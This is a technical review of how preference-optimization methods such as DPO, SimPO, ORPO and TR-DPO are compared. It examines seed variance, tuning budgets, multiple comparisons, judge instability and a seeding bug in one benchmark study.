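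Other measurements vary widely. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), standard deviations over three training seeds were 0.3 to 0.5 points, and the new method's gains over DPO were 3.9 to 4.6 points. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports standard deviations for DPO over five seeds on mathematics benchmarks, and these range from 0.2 to 5.7 points depending on the benchmark and model. Those seeds controlled only how the finished model sampled its answers, so the deviations don't include variation from training. When a paper reports "five seeds", it may mean five training runs or five rounds of sampling from one trained model.

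The training stages before and after DPO matter too. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five training sequences on three models and found that adding DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. Its effect on a later reinforcement learning stage varied between models.

Researchers can pair runs by seed, just as they pair answers by prompt. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), about models trained to describe their own internal activity, computed DPO's gain over SFT separately for each of five seeds. The gains on one score averaged 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Pairing helps if a seed that raises one method's score tends to raise the other's, for instance because both methods see the data in the same order. GAPO's gains over SimPO varied less than SimPO's own scores, which fits this pattern, but three seeds are too few to confirm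 it.

### The best of many runs

Suppose a team tries $k$ settings that are all equally good, and the scores differ only by chance. The probability that every score is below $x$ is $F(x)^k$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that a single score is. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best score. Its average, as *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) sets out, is

$$E[\max] = \int x \, k \, f(x) \, F(x)^{k-1} \, dx$$

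where $f$ is the density of a single score. For normally distributed scores, the best of 5 is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, these are 1.6 and 2.6 points. A method with 20 tries therefore gains about one point over an identical method with 5.

Published grids can be this unequal. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 5 DPO settings and 24 SimPO settings at each learning rate and run length. Under the same assumptions, SimPO's best would beat DPO's by 1.1 points on average with those grids.

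That figure is probably too high for a real grid, because nearby settings are not independent draws. Runs with γ at 1.4 and 1.6, on the same data in the same order, produce similar models with similar luck. If the 24 combinations behaved like 8 independent ones, SimPO's advantage would fall to 0.4 points. Real differences between settings also reduce the effect of luck, since clearly worse settings are unlikely to produce the best score.

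*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave DPO and SimPO more similar tuning budgets. It searched 7 values of β for DPO and 12 hyperparameter combinations for SimPO at a fixed learning rate, then tried four more learning rates with each method's two best settings. SimPO therefore had 20 runs and DPO had 15, which gives SimPO an expected advantage of only about 0.2 points.

### Choosing settings on the benchmark

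The best score overstates a method's quality most when a team uses the same prompts to choose the settings and to report the result. Yang and colleagues varied CPO's margin coefficient γ from 0.10 to 0.40 and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Scores were low when γ was below 0.20. From 0.20 upwards, length-controlled win rates lay between 30.9% and 34.0% with no clear trend, and the best came from γ = 0.25, the value used for the main results. That score was 1.6 points above the average of the five settings from 0.20 to 0.40, a gap slightly larger than CPO's length-controlled lead over DPO. Some of the gap may be real, but the sweep does not show how much is due to chance.

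Cho and colleagues tested four values for the size of GAPO's parameter change, also on AlpacaEval 2. These are the raw win rates, with SimPO's from the main comparison:

| | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.10 | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 37.9% | 38.7% | 37.3% | 37.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3 Base | 20.8% | 23.7% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 20.3% |

On Mistral, GAPO beat SimPO at every value, so the choice of value hardly affects the conclusion. On Llama 3, GAPO was clearly ahead only at 0.05, the value used in the main results. That peak, three points above the results at both neighbouring values, could be a real effect or a lucky run.

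The three-seed experiment on Mistral partly guards against chance. Cho and colleagues developed GAPO on a fourth seed and reported that seed separately. GAPO's length-controlled win rate was 35.7% on the development seed and averaged 34.5% on the new ones, while its lead over SimPO fell from 3.6 to 3.1 points. New seeds remove luck in training, but they don't correct for settings that happen to suit the 805 prompts. A team would need to choose the settings on a separate set of prompts to correct for that.

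### Expected validation performance

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same number of tries. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed estimating how good the best result would be after $n$ tries, for every $n$ up to the number of runs actually made. If a team has drawn $N$ settings at random and sorted their scores on validation data from lowest, $v_1$, to highest, $v_N$, the estimate is

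$$\hat{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \left[ \left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n \right]$$

The bracket is the probability that $v_i$ is the best of $n$ scores drawn with replacement from the $N$ results. Plotting the estimate against $n$ gives a curve for each method, with no extra training runs.

One experiment tried 50 random settings for each of two classifiers of film reviews. Simple logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 tries, but a neural network did better with more. A claim that either classifier is better is therefore incomplete without the number of tries.

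Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that this estimator is biased, with a tendency to come out too low. Drawing without replacement removes the bias:

$$\hat{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_{i=n}^{N} v_i \, \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Suppose five DPO runs score 20, 21, 22, 23 and 25. Both formulas give the mean, 22.2, for one try. For two tries, the original formula gives 23.2 and the corrected one gives 23.4. For five tries, the original gives 24.3 and the corrected one gives 25.

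To compare DPO's 5 settings with SimPO's 24, one would read both curves at $n = 5$ or below. The method assumes random draws from the search range, so it suits a random search better than a grid. A badly chosen range still lowers the whole curve, and the individual scores are still partly luck. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains that the largest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the best true value, and proves that no unbiased estimator exists in general. A team can avoid the overstatement by rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds and testing it on new prompts.

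### Multiple comparisons

A 5% significance level gives, on average, one false positive in 20 tests of equally good methods. If a team runs independent tests of 20 variants that perform the same as DPO, the chance that at least one differs significantly is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each variant must then differ from DPO by 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96, or about 4.6 points instead of 3.0 on AlpacaEval 2.

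The tests are not independent if every variant is compared with the same DPO run. An unlucky DPO run makes all 20 variants look better at once, so false positives occur in groups. Repeating the DPO baseline with several seeds is therefore more useful than repeating any single variant.

Several small gains can also be stronger evidence together than individually. Pan and colleagues propose running DPO a second time from the original model, with an already optimized model as the reference. They compared this with ordinary DPO and SimPO on four models, for eight comparisons in all. The length-controlled gains ranged from 1.1 to 5.0 points, and several would not be significant alone. But all eight were positive, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if the comparisons were independent. They share the same test prompts and some of the same training runs, so the true probability is higher,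 but chance is still a poor explanation for the average gain of 2.5 points. These results don't show whether the gain comes from the new reference model or from the extra training.

### How many prompts and seeds would be enough?

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference $\delta$ must be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors. Using the paired standard error from above, the required number of prompts is

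$$N = \frac{2.8^2 \, p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

To detect a gain of 2 points at a win rate of 25%, a benchmark needs about 3,700 prompts, more than four times the 805 in AlpacaEval 2. With 805 prompts, the power is only about 26%, so about three out of four comparisons would miss the gain. The rest would exaggerate it, because only measured gains above 3 points are significant.

Adding prompts to a benchmark does not reduce the variation between training runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points across runs, detecting a 2-point gain takes about eight training seeds per method, even with unlimited prompts.

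### The judge

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on fixed answers at a sampling temperature of zero, which should make the output repeatable. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still changed 5.3% of its verdicts on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9% on Arena-Hard. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% on Arena-Hard, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average of 13.6% on another set of tasks.

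If 5.3% of 805 verdicts differ between two runs, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt the tested model, the win rate typically moves by about 0.8 points. That shift is large enough to reverse a half-point lead, but it is smaller than the error from the limited number of prompts. Ayyagari likewise attributes most of the uncertainty in the overall rankings to the prompts. Ten models of varied strength kept nearly the same order in every run with the main judge, but four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be significant.

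Replacing the judge had a larger effect. Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs on Arena-Hard in opposite orders. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in average scores on a safety benchmark. Averaging over several judges reduces this part of the error, but adding prompts does not. When the same judge scores two methods, its general strictness cancels out, but any bias toward one method's style remains.

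The best-known preference of this kind is for length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model in reinforcement learning with a formula that rewarded only an answer's length, up to a target. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting model's answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time on one dataset and 64% on another. With the learned reward model, the figures were 58% and 63%. Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% and 52% of the time, so the training had changed more than length. Still, the length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, which was supposed to measure quality. New seeds and more prompts would not expose a bias toward length, because it favours the same method every time.

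## What do comparisons at default settings show?

Tuning every method takes a lot of compute. The eight-loss comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU-hours. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 preference losses and four model sizes in about 235 GPU-hours. Instead of searching for the best settings, Li fixed them in advance and repeated runs with new seeds. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, and Li concluded that changing the loss function brings negligible gains. The results are better evidence of how the methods perform as supplied, and they do not support a conclusion as strong as Li's.

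### Equal settings and equal tuning

A comparison without tuning can give every method identical settings or use the defaults published for each one. Identical settings rule out the most obvious schedule confounds, because no method gets extra epochs or a higher peak learning rate. However, they may suit some methods better than others.

Suppose that DPO works best at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and a new loss at $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Both reach a win rate of 25% at their best rate and lose two points for each doubling or halving away from it. A comparison at a shared rate would then give one of these results:

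| Shared learning rate | DPO | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 25% | 21% |
| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 23% | 23% |
| $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 21% | 25% |

All three comparisons use the same settings for each method, but they disagree about which method is better. Equal tuning, which gives each method the same number of tries over a range that suits it, would show a tie at 25% here. Shared settings often come from the baseline's defaults, which favours the baseline. Sharing β is even riskier because its units differ between methods.

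Using published defaults avoids this mismatch but reintroduces the schedule differences. For example, ORPO trains for up to ten epochs and SimPO for one. The defaults also reflect unequal amounts of earlier tuning, on different models and data.

Even a method's default can be unclear. Meng and colleagues list a different SimPO setting for each of their four starting models, with γ between 0.3 and 1.6. Swift, a training library, defaults to a β of 2.0 and a γ of 1.0, but it also adds an SFT loss with a weight of 1.0, which users have to set to zero to get the original SimPO. The extra term could matter a great deal, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found that removing a similar one from ORPO's second stage raised its win rate by more than ten points.

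### Twenty losses, five seeds each

Li built oxRL, a training framework in which 51 methods share the same code for everything except the loss and the components it needs. The starting models were the Instruct versions of Qwen 2.5. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K training set.

Every method used a peak learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with warm-up over the first tenth of the run followed by cosine decay. Each run lasted three epochs of 400 small batches, and each update combined eight prompts. The listed configuration implies one prompt per small batch, which would give only 150 updates per run. Li tested the models on 1,319 other GSM8K problems using greedy decoding and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly in the expected format.

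For the main comparison of losses, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. These are some of the results:

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60% | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
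| KTO | 50.48% | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | | |
| BetaDPO | 45.75% | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

The p-values come from Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread. With 19 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026. Only SimPO's p-value fell below that threshold, and SimPO did worse than DPO. Li compares the result to an earlier audit of image generators, in which most new losses did not beat the original.

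### Only gaps of about six points could pass

The spread between seeds determines how large a gap must be to reach significance. If a variant varies as much as DPO does, the difference between their five-run averages has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2.27^2 + 2.27^2}{5}} \approx 1.44$$

With five runs per method and a threshold of 0.0026, a difference counts only if it exceeds 4.30 standard errors, or about 6.2 points. A variant that improved DPO's accuracy by five points could therefore have been recorded as no improvement.

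Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a gain of one point. The published spreads imply that five seeds give about 1% power to detect a gain that small, and 80% power only for gains of nearly 8 points. Detecting a one-point gain reliably would take around 150 seeds per method.

ORPO's lead of 4.1 points is therefore inconclusive. Its runs varied little, which reduces the standard error to 1.05. But nearly all the uncertainty comes from DPO's five runs, so the test uses a larger multiple of the standard error, and a gap must still be about 6.3 points to be significant. With the same correction for 19 comparisons, the confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from about −2 to +10 points. Around a dozen seeds per method would usually be enough to detect a gap of four points.

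### Evidence that the losses do differ

Comparing each variant with DPO separately is a weak test of whether the choice of loss matters. Another test is whether the losses' averages differ by more than chance would produce. This test excludes SimPO and AlphaPO, a generalization of SimPO, because they score far below the rest. Given the spread between seeds, the five-run averages of the other 18 losses would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points if the losses were equally good. The actual standard deviation is 2.4 points. According to an analysis of variance, the standard test for this question, the probability that chance alone would produce such a difference is well below one in a thousand.

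At these settings, the losses did perform differently, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points once the noise is removed. DPO ranks twelfth of the 20, so the data don't show that it is as good as the best variant. They also don't show that the losses themselves caused the differences, because some may have suited the shared settings better than others.

Li puts the effect of the loss function at about one point and that of model size at roughly 50. The one-point figure matches the first runs with the two smallest models, where the gap between the best and worst of DPO, IPO and KTO was 0.7 points at 0.5B and 1.2 at 1.5B. The gap was 3.2 points after Li fixed a bug and repeated the 1.5B runs, and 3.6 points at 7B.

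The top two variants, ORPO and DPOP, may both help keep the probability of good answers high. ORPO includes an SFT term, and DPOP penalizes the model when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Plain SFT reached 54.36% at this size, slightly more than any of the 20 preference losses, although it trained on GSM8K's reference solutions instead of the model's own answers. On this task, keeping good answers probable may matter more than separating them from bad ones.

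Meng and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their GSM8K results, where most preference methods lowered accuracy in at least one setup. They attribute ORPO's better record to its SFT term, but ORPO did not consistently beat DPO. It scored 42.2% against DPO's 21.8% on Mistral Base, but 36.9% against 40.3% on Mistral Instruct.

### SimPO at DPO's β

SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points is about eight standard errors, so its settings are a more plausible explanation than chance. Li describes the variant study as using each method's published defaults, but lists a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5 for SimPO in a separate comparison of eight algorithms. Both studies probably used these values, because SimPO scored almost the same in the comparison (38.7%) as in the variant study (38.2%). That β is DPO's usual default and is at least twenty times smaller than the values Meng and colleagues recommend for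 SimPO.

SimPO's target for the gap in average log-probability per token is γ/β. In the four settings that Meng and colleagues chose, it lies between 0.12 and 0.8. In Li's setting, it is 5. To reach that target, the chosen answer's tokens would have to be about 150 times as likely, on average, as the rejected answer's. The loss therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart almost as hard as at the start:

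| Gap per token | Weight left, β = 2 and γ = 1 | Weight left, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 | Loss, β = 2 and γ = 1 | Loss, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 37% | 96% | 0.31 | 0.91 |

Li observed that SimPO's validation loss stayed flat when a 0.5B model was trained. The loss formula predicts this at a β of 0.1, because even a large change in the model hardly lowers the loss.

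The wrong β may not explain the whole deficit. If the gap per token stayed well below 1 throughout these short runs, the training signal would have been almost as steady at the recommended β, and SimPO might still have done badly. But β clearly matters for SimPO on maths. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned it on larger Qwen2.5 models, the best value was 20, two hundred times Li's, and SimPO was only 1.3 points behind DPO. Li could have tested the effect of β with five more SimPO runs at a β of 2, which would have taken little more than an hour on one GPU.

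Poor settings can prevent a variant from winning. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' summarization experiments, tuning β alone improved ASFT by 43 points. The lack of a winning variant therefore does not support Li's argument that tuning is unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

### A bug that made every seed the same

Li's first repetitions of each SFT or preference run were given different seeds but produced the same model, because they all processed the same data in the same order. oxRL is built on the PyTorch library, which uses a component called DistributedSampler to order training data when distributing it between GPUs. DistributedSampler uses a seed of 0 unless the program supplies another, and oxRL did not pass on the run's seed.

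The results looked perfectly reproducible. With three nominal seeds, DPO scored 51.18% each time at 1.5B, and SimPO's score was 43.44%. After fixing the bug, Li trained five methods at this size again:

| Method | Before the fix | Three real seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66% | 53.90%, 55.19%, 53.98% | 54.36% |
| IPO | 52.39% | 52.54%, 52.16%, 52.01% | 52.24% |
| KTO | 51.71% | 51.33%, 53.22%, 48.90% | 51.15% |
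| DPO | 51.18% | 49.58%, 49.43%, 48.22% | 49.08% |
| SimPO | 43.44% | 36.85%, 38.06%, 41.09% | 38.67% |

The methods ranked in the same order, but the original DPO and SimPO scores were higher than any of their reruns. SimPO's original score was 4.8 points above its rerun average, with an apparent standard deviation of zero.

The bug may have affected the 100 runs of the variant study. Li reports that for 12 of the 20 losses, the final loss value was identical on all five seeds, as the bug would cause. But the accuracies vary between seeds for all 20, and identical models would have given identical answers. SimPO's average of 38.2% in that study is also close to the repaired runs and far from the original 43.4%. The accuracies therefore probably come from repaired runs, and the remark about identical losses from older ones. If the remark applies to the reported runs, the t-tests and the analysis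 of variance above are unreliable.

### Did SimPO become the best method at 7B?

The comparison across model sizes covered SFT, four preference methods and three kinds of online reinforcement learning, which trains on answers the model generates during the run. Li ran the online methods only on the two smallest models. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for the other methods. Its last column uses a flexible scoring rule that also accepts answers in other formats.

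| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.56% | 31.16% | 10.69% | 75.82% | |
| SFT | 33.97% | 54.36% | 18.35% | 76.42% | 80.29% |
| DPO | 33.97% | 49.08% | 14.44% | 83.85% | 84.99% |
| IPO | 34.50% | 52.24% | | 81.35% | 83.09% |
| KTO | 33.81% | 51.15% | 15.31% | 80.21% | 82.49% |
| SimPO | 26.08% | 38.67% | 6.90% | 85.82% | 80.97% |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B, which Li calls a complete reversal driven by model size. Its lead over DPO at 7B is 2.0 points, or 26 problems out of 1,319. Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the bug, so each score comes from a single order of the data. At 1.5B, one data order had inflated SimPO's score by more than twice that lead.

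Under the flexible rule, DPO ranks first at 7B and SimPO fourth. Li attributes the difference between the strict and flexible rankings to SimPO's exceptionally well-formatted answers. Another possible explanation is that the flexible rule in the evaluation software takes the last number in the output, so a model that gives the right answer in the right format and then keeps writing can pass the strict rule and fail the flexible one. SFT falls from first in accuracy at 1.5B to last at 7B under both rules.

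The columns differ in how the models were trained as well as in model size. Li trained the smaller models in the table in full but lacked the hardware to do this at 7B, and so used LoRA for those models, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. To check whether this mattered, Li also trained three methods with LoRA at 3B and found little change. However, SFT and SimPO scored exactly the same with LoRA as in the original full runs, 18.04% and 6.90% respectively. Two such different kinds of training would rarely produce scores that match to the hundredth of a point for both methods, so the check needs repeating.

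The length of the runs may also have differed. Li lists one training configuration for all sizes, but SFT took about 12 minutes at 3B and 330 minutes at 7B, each on one GPU of the same type. A model a little over twice as large should not take 27 times as long to train. The 7B models may have trained on far more data, or something else, such as a shortage of GPU memory, may have slowed training. If they did train on more data, the reversal could be an effect of the schedule.

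Li also tested the 1.5B models on harder competition maths and on three benchmarks of general reasoning. SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and the best online method were within 0.54 points of each other on the maths, and the general averages of all six trained methods were within 0.47. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm hardly matters outside the task used for training. But all the general averages were within 0.3 points of the untrained model's. Training had almost no effect on the general benchmarks, so they are a weak test of differences between the losses.

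### How a baseline score outlives its search

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed Selective DPO, which removes the preference pairs that are hardest for a model and trains on the rest. They took the results for DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO from Meng and colleagues. For SimPO and another variant, WPO, they reran the released code on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They tuned the learning rate for all their own runs.

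The resulting comparison mixes baselines from two hyperparameter searches. The copied IPO score on Mistral Base, 11.8%, is less than half the 24.5% that Gorbatovski and colleagues reached after a wider search of β. A new method that scored 20% would beat the copied baseline by about eight points but fall more than four points short of the better-tuned one.

Copying also makes it harder to match the evaluation. Meng and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.7 for Mistral Base and 0.9 for Llama 3, and chose the Llama 3 temperature by searching with a DPO model. Unless a later team uses the same temperatures, part of the difference in scores may come from how the models generated their answers.

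Gao and colleagues have better evidence for their main claim, that removing hard pairs helps DPO, than for Selective DPO's ranking against IPO, KTO and ORPO, which depends on other researchers' baselines. To test the main claim, they trained DPO themselves on four models and two datasets, with a tuned learning rate and three seeds, and removing hard pairs still helped.

### Methods as supplied

Many users never tune a method. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports that TRL, a widely used training library, implements more than 75 post-training methods, and few teams could tune even a tenth of them. Li's results are directly relevant to someone who picks a method from such a list and leaves β at 0.1. SimPO would probably do badly on grade-school maths with a small model, and no variant is a proven improvement on DPO.

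This advice applies to a particular combination of loss, code and settings. Switching from oxRL to Swift would change SimPO's β from 0.1 to 2.0 and add an SFT term, although the method's name would stay the same. A name can be ambiguous even within one project. Li's paper describes ODPO as online DPO, while oxRL's documentation describes it as DPO with a learned offset to the margin. A team can check how much a ranking depends on the settings by running each method once at DPO's defaults and once at its own defaults. If the order changes, the comparison has not isolated the effect of the loss.

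## Do gains from repeated rounds come from restarts and extra training?

Several methods improve on DPO by training in rounds or by replacing the reference model during training. These changes can give the model more updates, restart the learning rate after it has decayed, and let the model drift further from its starting point. Any of the three could raise a score by itself. Where researchers tested longer DPO training as a control, it added little. None of them tested restarts alone, so it is unknown how much of the gains comes from restarts.

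### Five methods and what they change

TR-DPO keeps DPO's single training run but lets the reference model change. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, proposed two versions. The hard update copies the current model into the reference every τ updates. The soft update moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the current model's after every update:

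$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

Stepwise DPO (*sDPO*; Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits the available pairs into chunks and runs DPO on one chunk after another. Each run starts from the previous run's model and also uses it as the reference. Pre-DPO (Pan and colleagues) trains the SFT model against a reference already trained with DPO or SimPO.

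The remaining two methods generate new answers between rounds. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. SPIN takes the chosen answers from an SFT dataset and the rejected ones from the latest version of the model. In iterative DPO, the model writes both answers and a reward model picks the better one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three such rounds in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, penalizing longer answers from the second round on.

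| Method | Updates to the final model | Restarts | Last run starts from | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO | Same as DPO | None | SFT model | Unchanged |
| Stepwise DPO, two chunks | Same as DPO | One | Previous round's model | Unchanged |
| Pre-DPO | Same as DPO, after a separate run for the reference | None | SFT model | Unchanged |
| SPIN, four rounds | Seven times the first round's | Three | Previous round's model | New rejected answers |
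| Iterative DPO, three rounds | Three one-epoch runs instead of one | Two | Previous round's model | New pairs |

### Three rounds against one long run

Suppose that one team trains on UltraFeedback for three one-epoch rounds of about 480 updates, each with cosine decay, and another trains for three epochs under a single cosine schedule. A cosine schedule averages half its peak, so over 1,440 updates the learning rates sum to 720 times the peak in both cases. Warm-up doesn't change this, because a linear warm-up also averages half the peak. The timing is different, however. In units of the peak learning rate, and leaving out warm-up, the sums are:

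| | First epoch | Second epoch | Third epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three one-epoch rounds | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| One three-epoch run | 438 | 240 | 42 |

In the repeated rounds, the learning rate returns to its peak twice. Summed over the third epoch, it is nearly six times as large as in the long run. A three-epoch DPO baseline therefore controls for the total amount of training but not for restarts.

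A new round usually resets the optimizer as well, so Adam's running averages start from zero. With the standard bias correction, the first update moves every parameter by the full learning rate. Later updates average over about ten noisy gradients, which partly cancel. If the gradients were pure noise, a typical later update would be about a quarter as large as the first. Warm-up offsets some of this difference.

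Replacing the reference also restores DPO's weight on each pair to its starting value. In the simplified model used earlier, with β at 0.1 and the SFT model as a fixed reference, the margin reaches 25.5 after 1,440 updates. With a new reference every 480 updates, it grows by 14.7 in each round, or 44 in total. A fixed reference with β at about 0.033 would also give 44. Updating the reference can act like lowering β, so a fair comparison has to tune β separately for fixed and updated references.

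### Five arms that would separate the causes

An experiment with five arms could separate extra training, restarts, the reference model and fresh answers:

| Arm | Updates | Times at peak learning rate | Reference | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 480 | 1 | SFT model | Original |
| Long run | 1,440 | 1 | SFT model | Original |
| Restarts only | 1,440 | 3 | SFT model | Original |
| Updated reference | 1,440 | 3 | Previous round's model | Original |
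| Fresh answers | 1,440 | 3 | Previous round's model | New each round |

Each row changes one thing from the row above it. If the long run scored 22%, restarts added half a point and the updated reference added two more, researchers could attribute those two points to the updated reference under that schedule. Every arm would need several seeds and its own search over β and the learning rate, because the expected differences are small. Researchers who prune neural networks already test restarts separately, under the name learning rate rewinding.

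All five papers include a single-round baseline, although TR-DPO's baselines on AlpacaEval 2 come from Meng and colleagues. Beyond that, they ran these arms or something close to them:

| Method | Long run | Restarts only | Updated reference, same answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO | No | No | Yes, without restarts | No |
| Stepwise DPO | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pre-DPO | Two epochs | No | Yes, without restarts | No |
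| SPIN | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | No | No | Yes |

None ran the restarts-only arm, and their results do not support even a rough estimate of what restarts contribute.

### Pre-DPO's control for extra training

Pan and colleagues say they used their two-stage search for all their preference optimization runs, so Pre-DPO had one search for its reference and another for its final run. The final runs worked best with β between 0.05 and 0.2, compared with 0.005 to 0.05 for ordinary DPO.

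To check whether the gain came from doubling the compute, they also trained DPO for two epochs. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO, one epoch | DPO, two epochs | Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.5% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Instruct | 36.3% | 35.2% | 39.3% |

The second epoch raised one model's score by half a point and lowered the other's by about a point, so extra passes do not explain Pre-DPO's lead. Pan and colleagues list the best settings for their main runs but not for the two-epoch runs. A lower learning rate or a different β might have made the second epoch more useful.

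The two-epoch run uses the same compute as Pre-DPO but trains its final model for longer. Pre-DPO returns to the SFT model, so its final model has had only one epoch of updates. Ordinary one-epoch DPO is closer to that amount of training, and Pre-DPO beat it by 2.0 and 3.0 points.

Pre-DPO still changes the schedule that is built into the loss. Write $g$ for the margin that the new reference has already gained over the SFT model on a given pair, and $m$ for the margin that the model in training has gained. The pair's weight, apart from the usual β in front, is

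$$\sigma\left(\beta(g - m)\right)$$

In ordinary DPO, $g$ is zero. If $g$ is 20 and β is 0.05, the weight starts at 0.73 instead of 0.5, and it falls to 0.5 instead of 0.27 when the margin reaches 20. The new reference acts like a target margin that differs from pair to pair. Pan and colleagues attribute the gains to these differences, arguing that the reference gives more weight to pairs the model can learn well. But the weights also stay higher on average throughout training. A DPO run with the same $g$ for every pair would show whether the differences matter.

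The evidence on what makes a good reference is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that training a model on UltraFeedback pairs raised its average log-ratio between the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs from −25 to 84. They took this as a sign of overfitting and warned against using such a model as a reference for the same data. Pan and colleagues recommend using a reference trained on the same data. They split UltraFeedback in half, trained a reference on each half and tried both references on both halves. The reference trained on the same half did better each time, with 13.9% against 12.9% on the first half and 14.1% against 13.8% on the second. Plain DPO scored 13.9% on the second half. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

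### Replacing the reference within one run

TR-DPO is useful evidence because it updates the reference without adding updates or restarting the learning rate. On Llama 3 Base it reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.7%, 9.5 points above DPO. More frequent replacement mostly helped:

| Updates between replacements (τ) | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements in one epoch | 1 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 29 |
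| Length-controlled win rate | 20.25% | 21.70% | 24.30% | 27.71% | 26.36% |

The DPO baseline weakens this result. Gorbatovski and colleagues copied its score of 18.2% from Meng and colleagues, but their own SFT model scored 2.3 points higher than Meng's. That advantage is larger than TR-DPO's lead with a single replacement. Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared eight values of α and five of τ on AlpacaEval 2 itself, and their main results use the best value of each for DPO.

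Tuning β might have produced much of the same gain. Replacing the reference model every 32 updates gives margins little time to grow, so the weights of all pairs stay close to their starting values. A very small β in DPO also keeps them close, but the search behind the copied baseline tried no value below 0.01. In the eight-loss comparison of 2026, which shares its first two authors with TR-DPO, DPO did best with a β below 0.01.

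Relative to each study's SFT model, TR-DPO gained 19.2 points, the copied DPO baseline 12.0, and the later, better-tuned DPO 16.6. By this rough comparison, better tuning would remove almost two thirds of TR-DPO's advantage. The IPO results are similar. Replacing the reference appeared to raise IPO from 14.4% to 29.5%, but the later study reached 28.2% by tuning IPO without replacing the reference.

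The two Instruct experiments started from the same Meta model, so neither began with a stronger one. In that setting, TR-DPO led by about nine points before controlling for length and by 2.5 to 3.2 points after. On Arena-Hard, the soft update gained 2.1 points and the hard update lost 0.2.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained their own DPO baselines for smaller experiments with Pythia, a family of open models. They compared both update rules of TR-DPO with DPO at three model sizes, on dialogue and summarization. TR-DPO won eight of the twelve comparisons and lost four. Each comparison used 500 prompts, too few to distinguish most of the results from chance.

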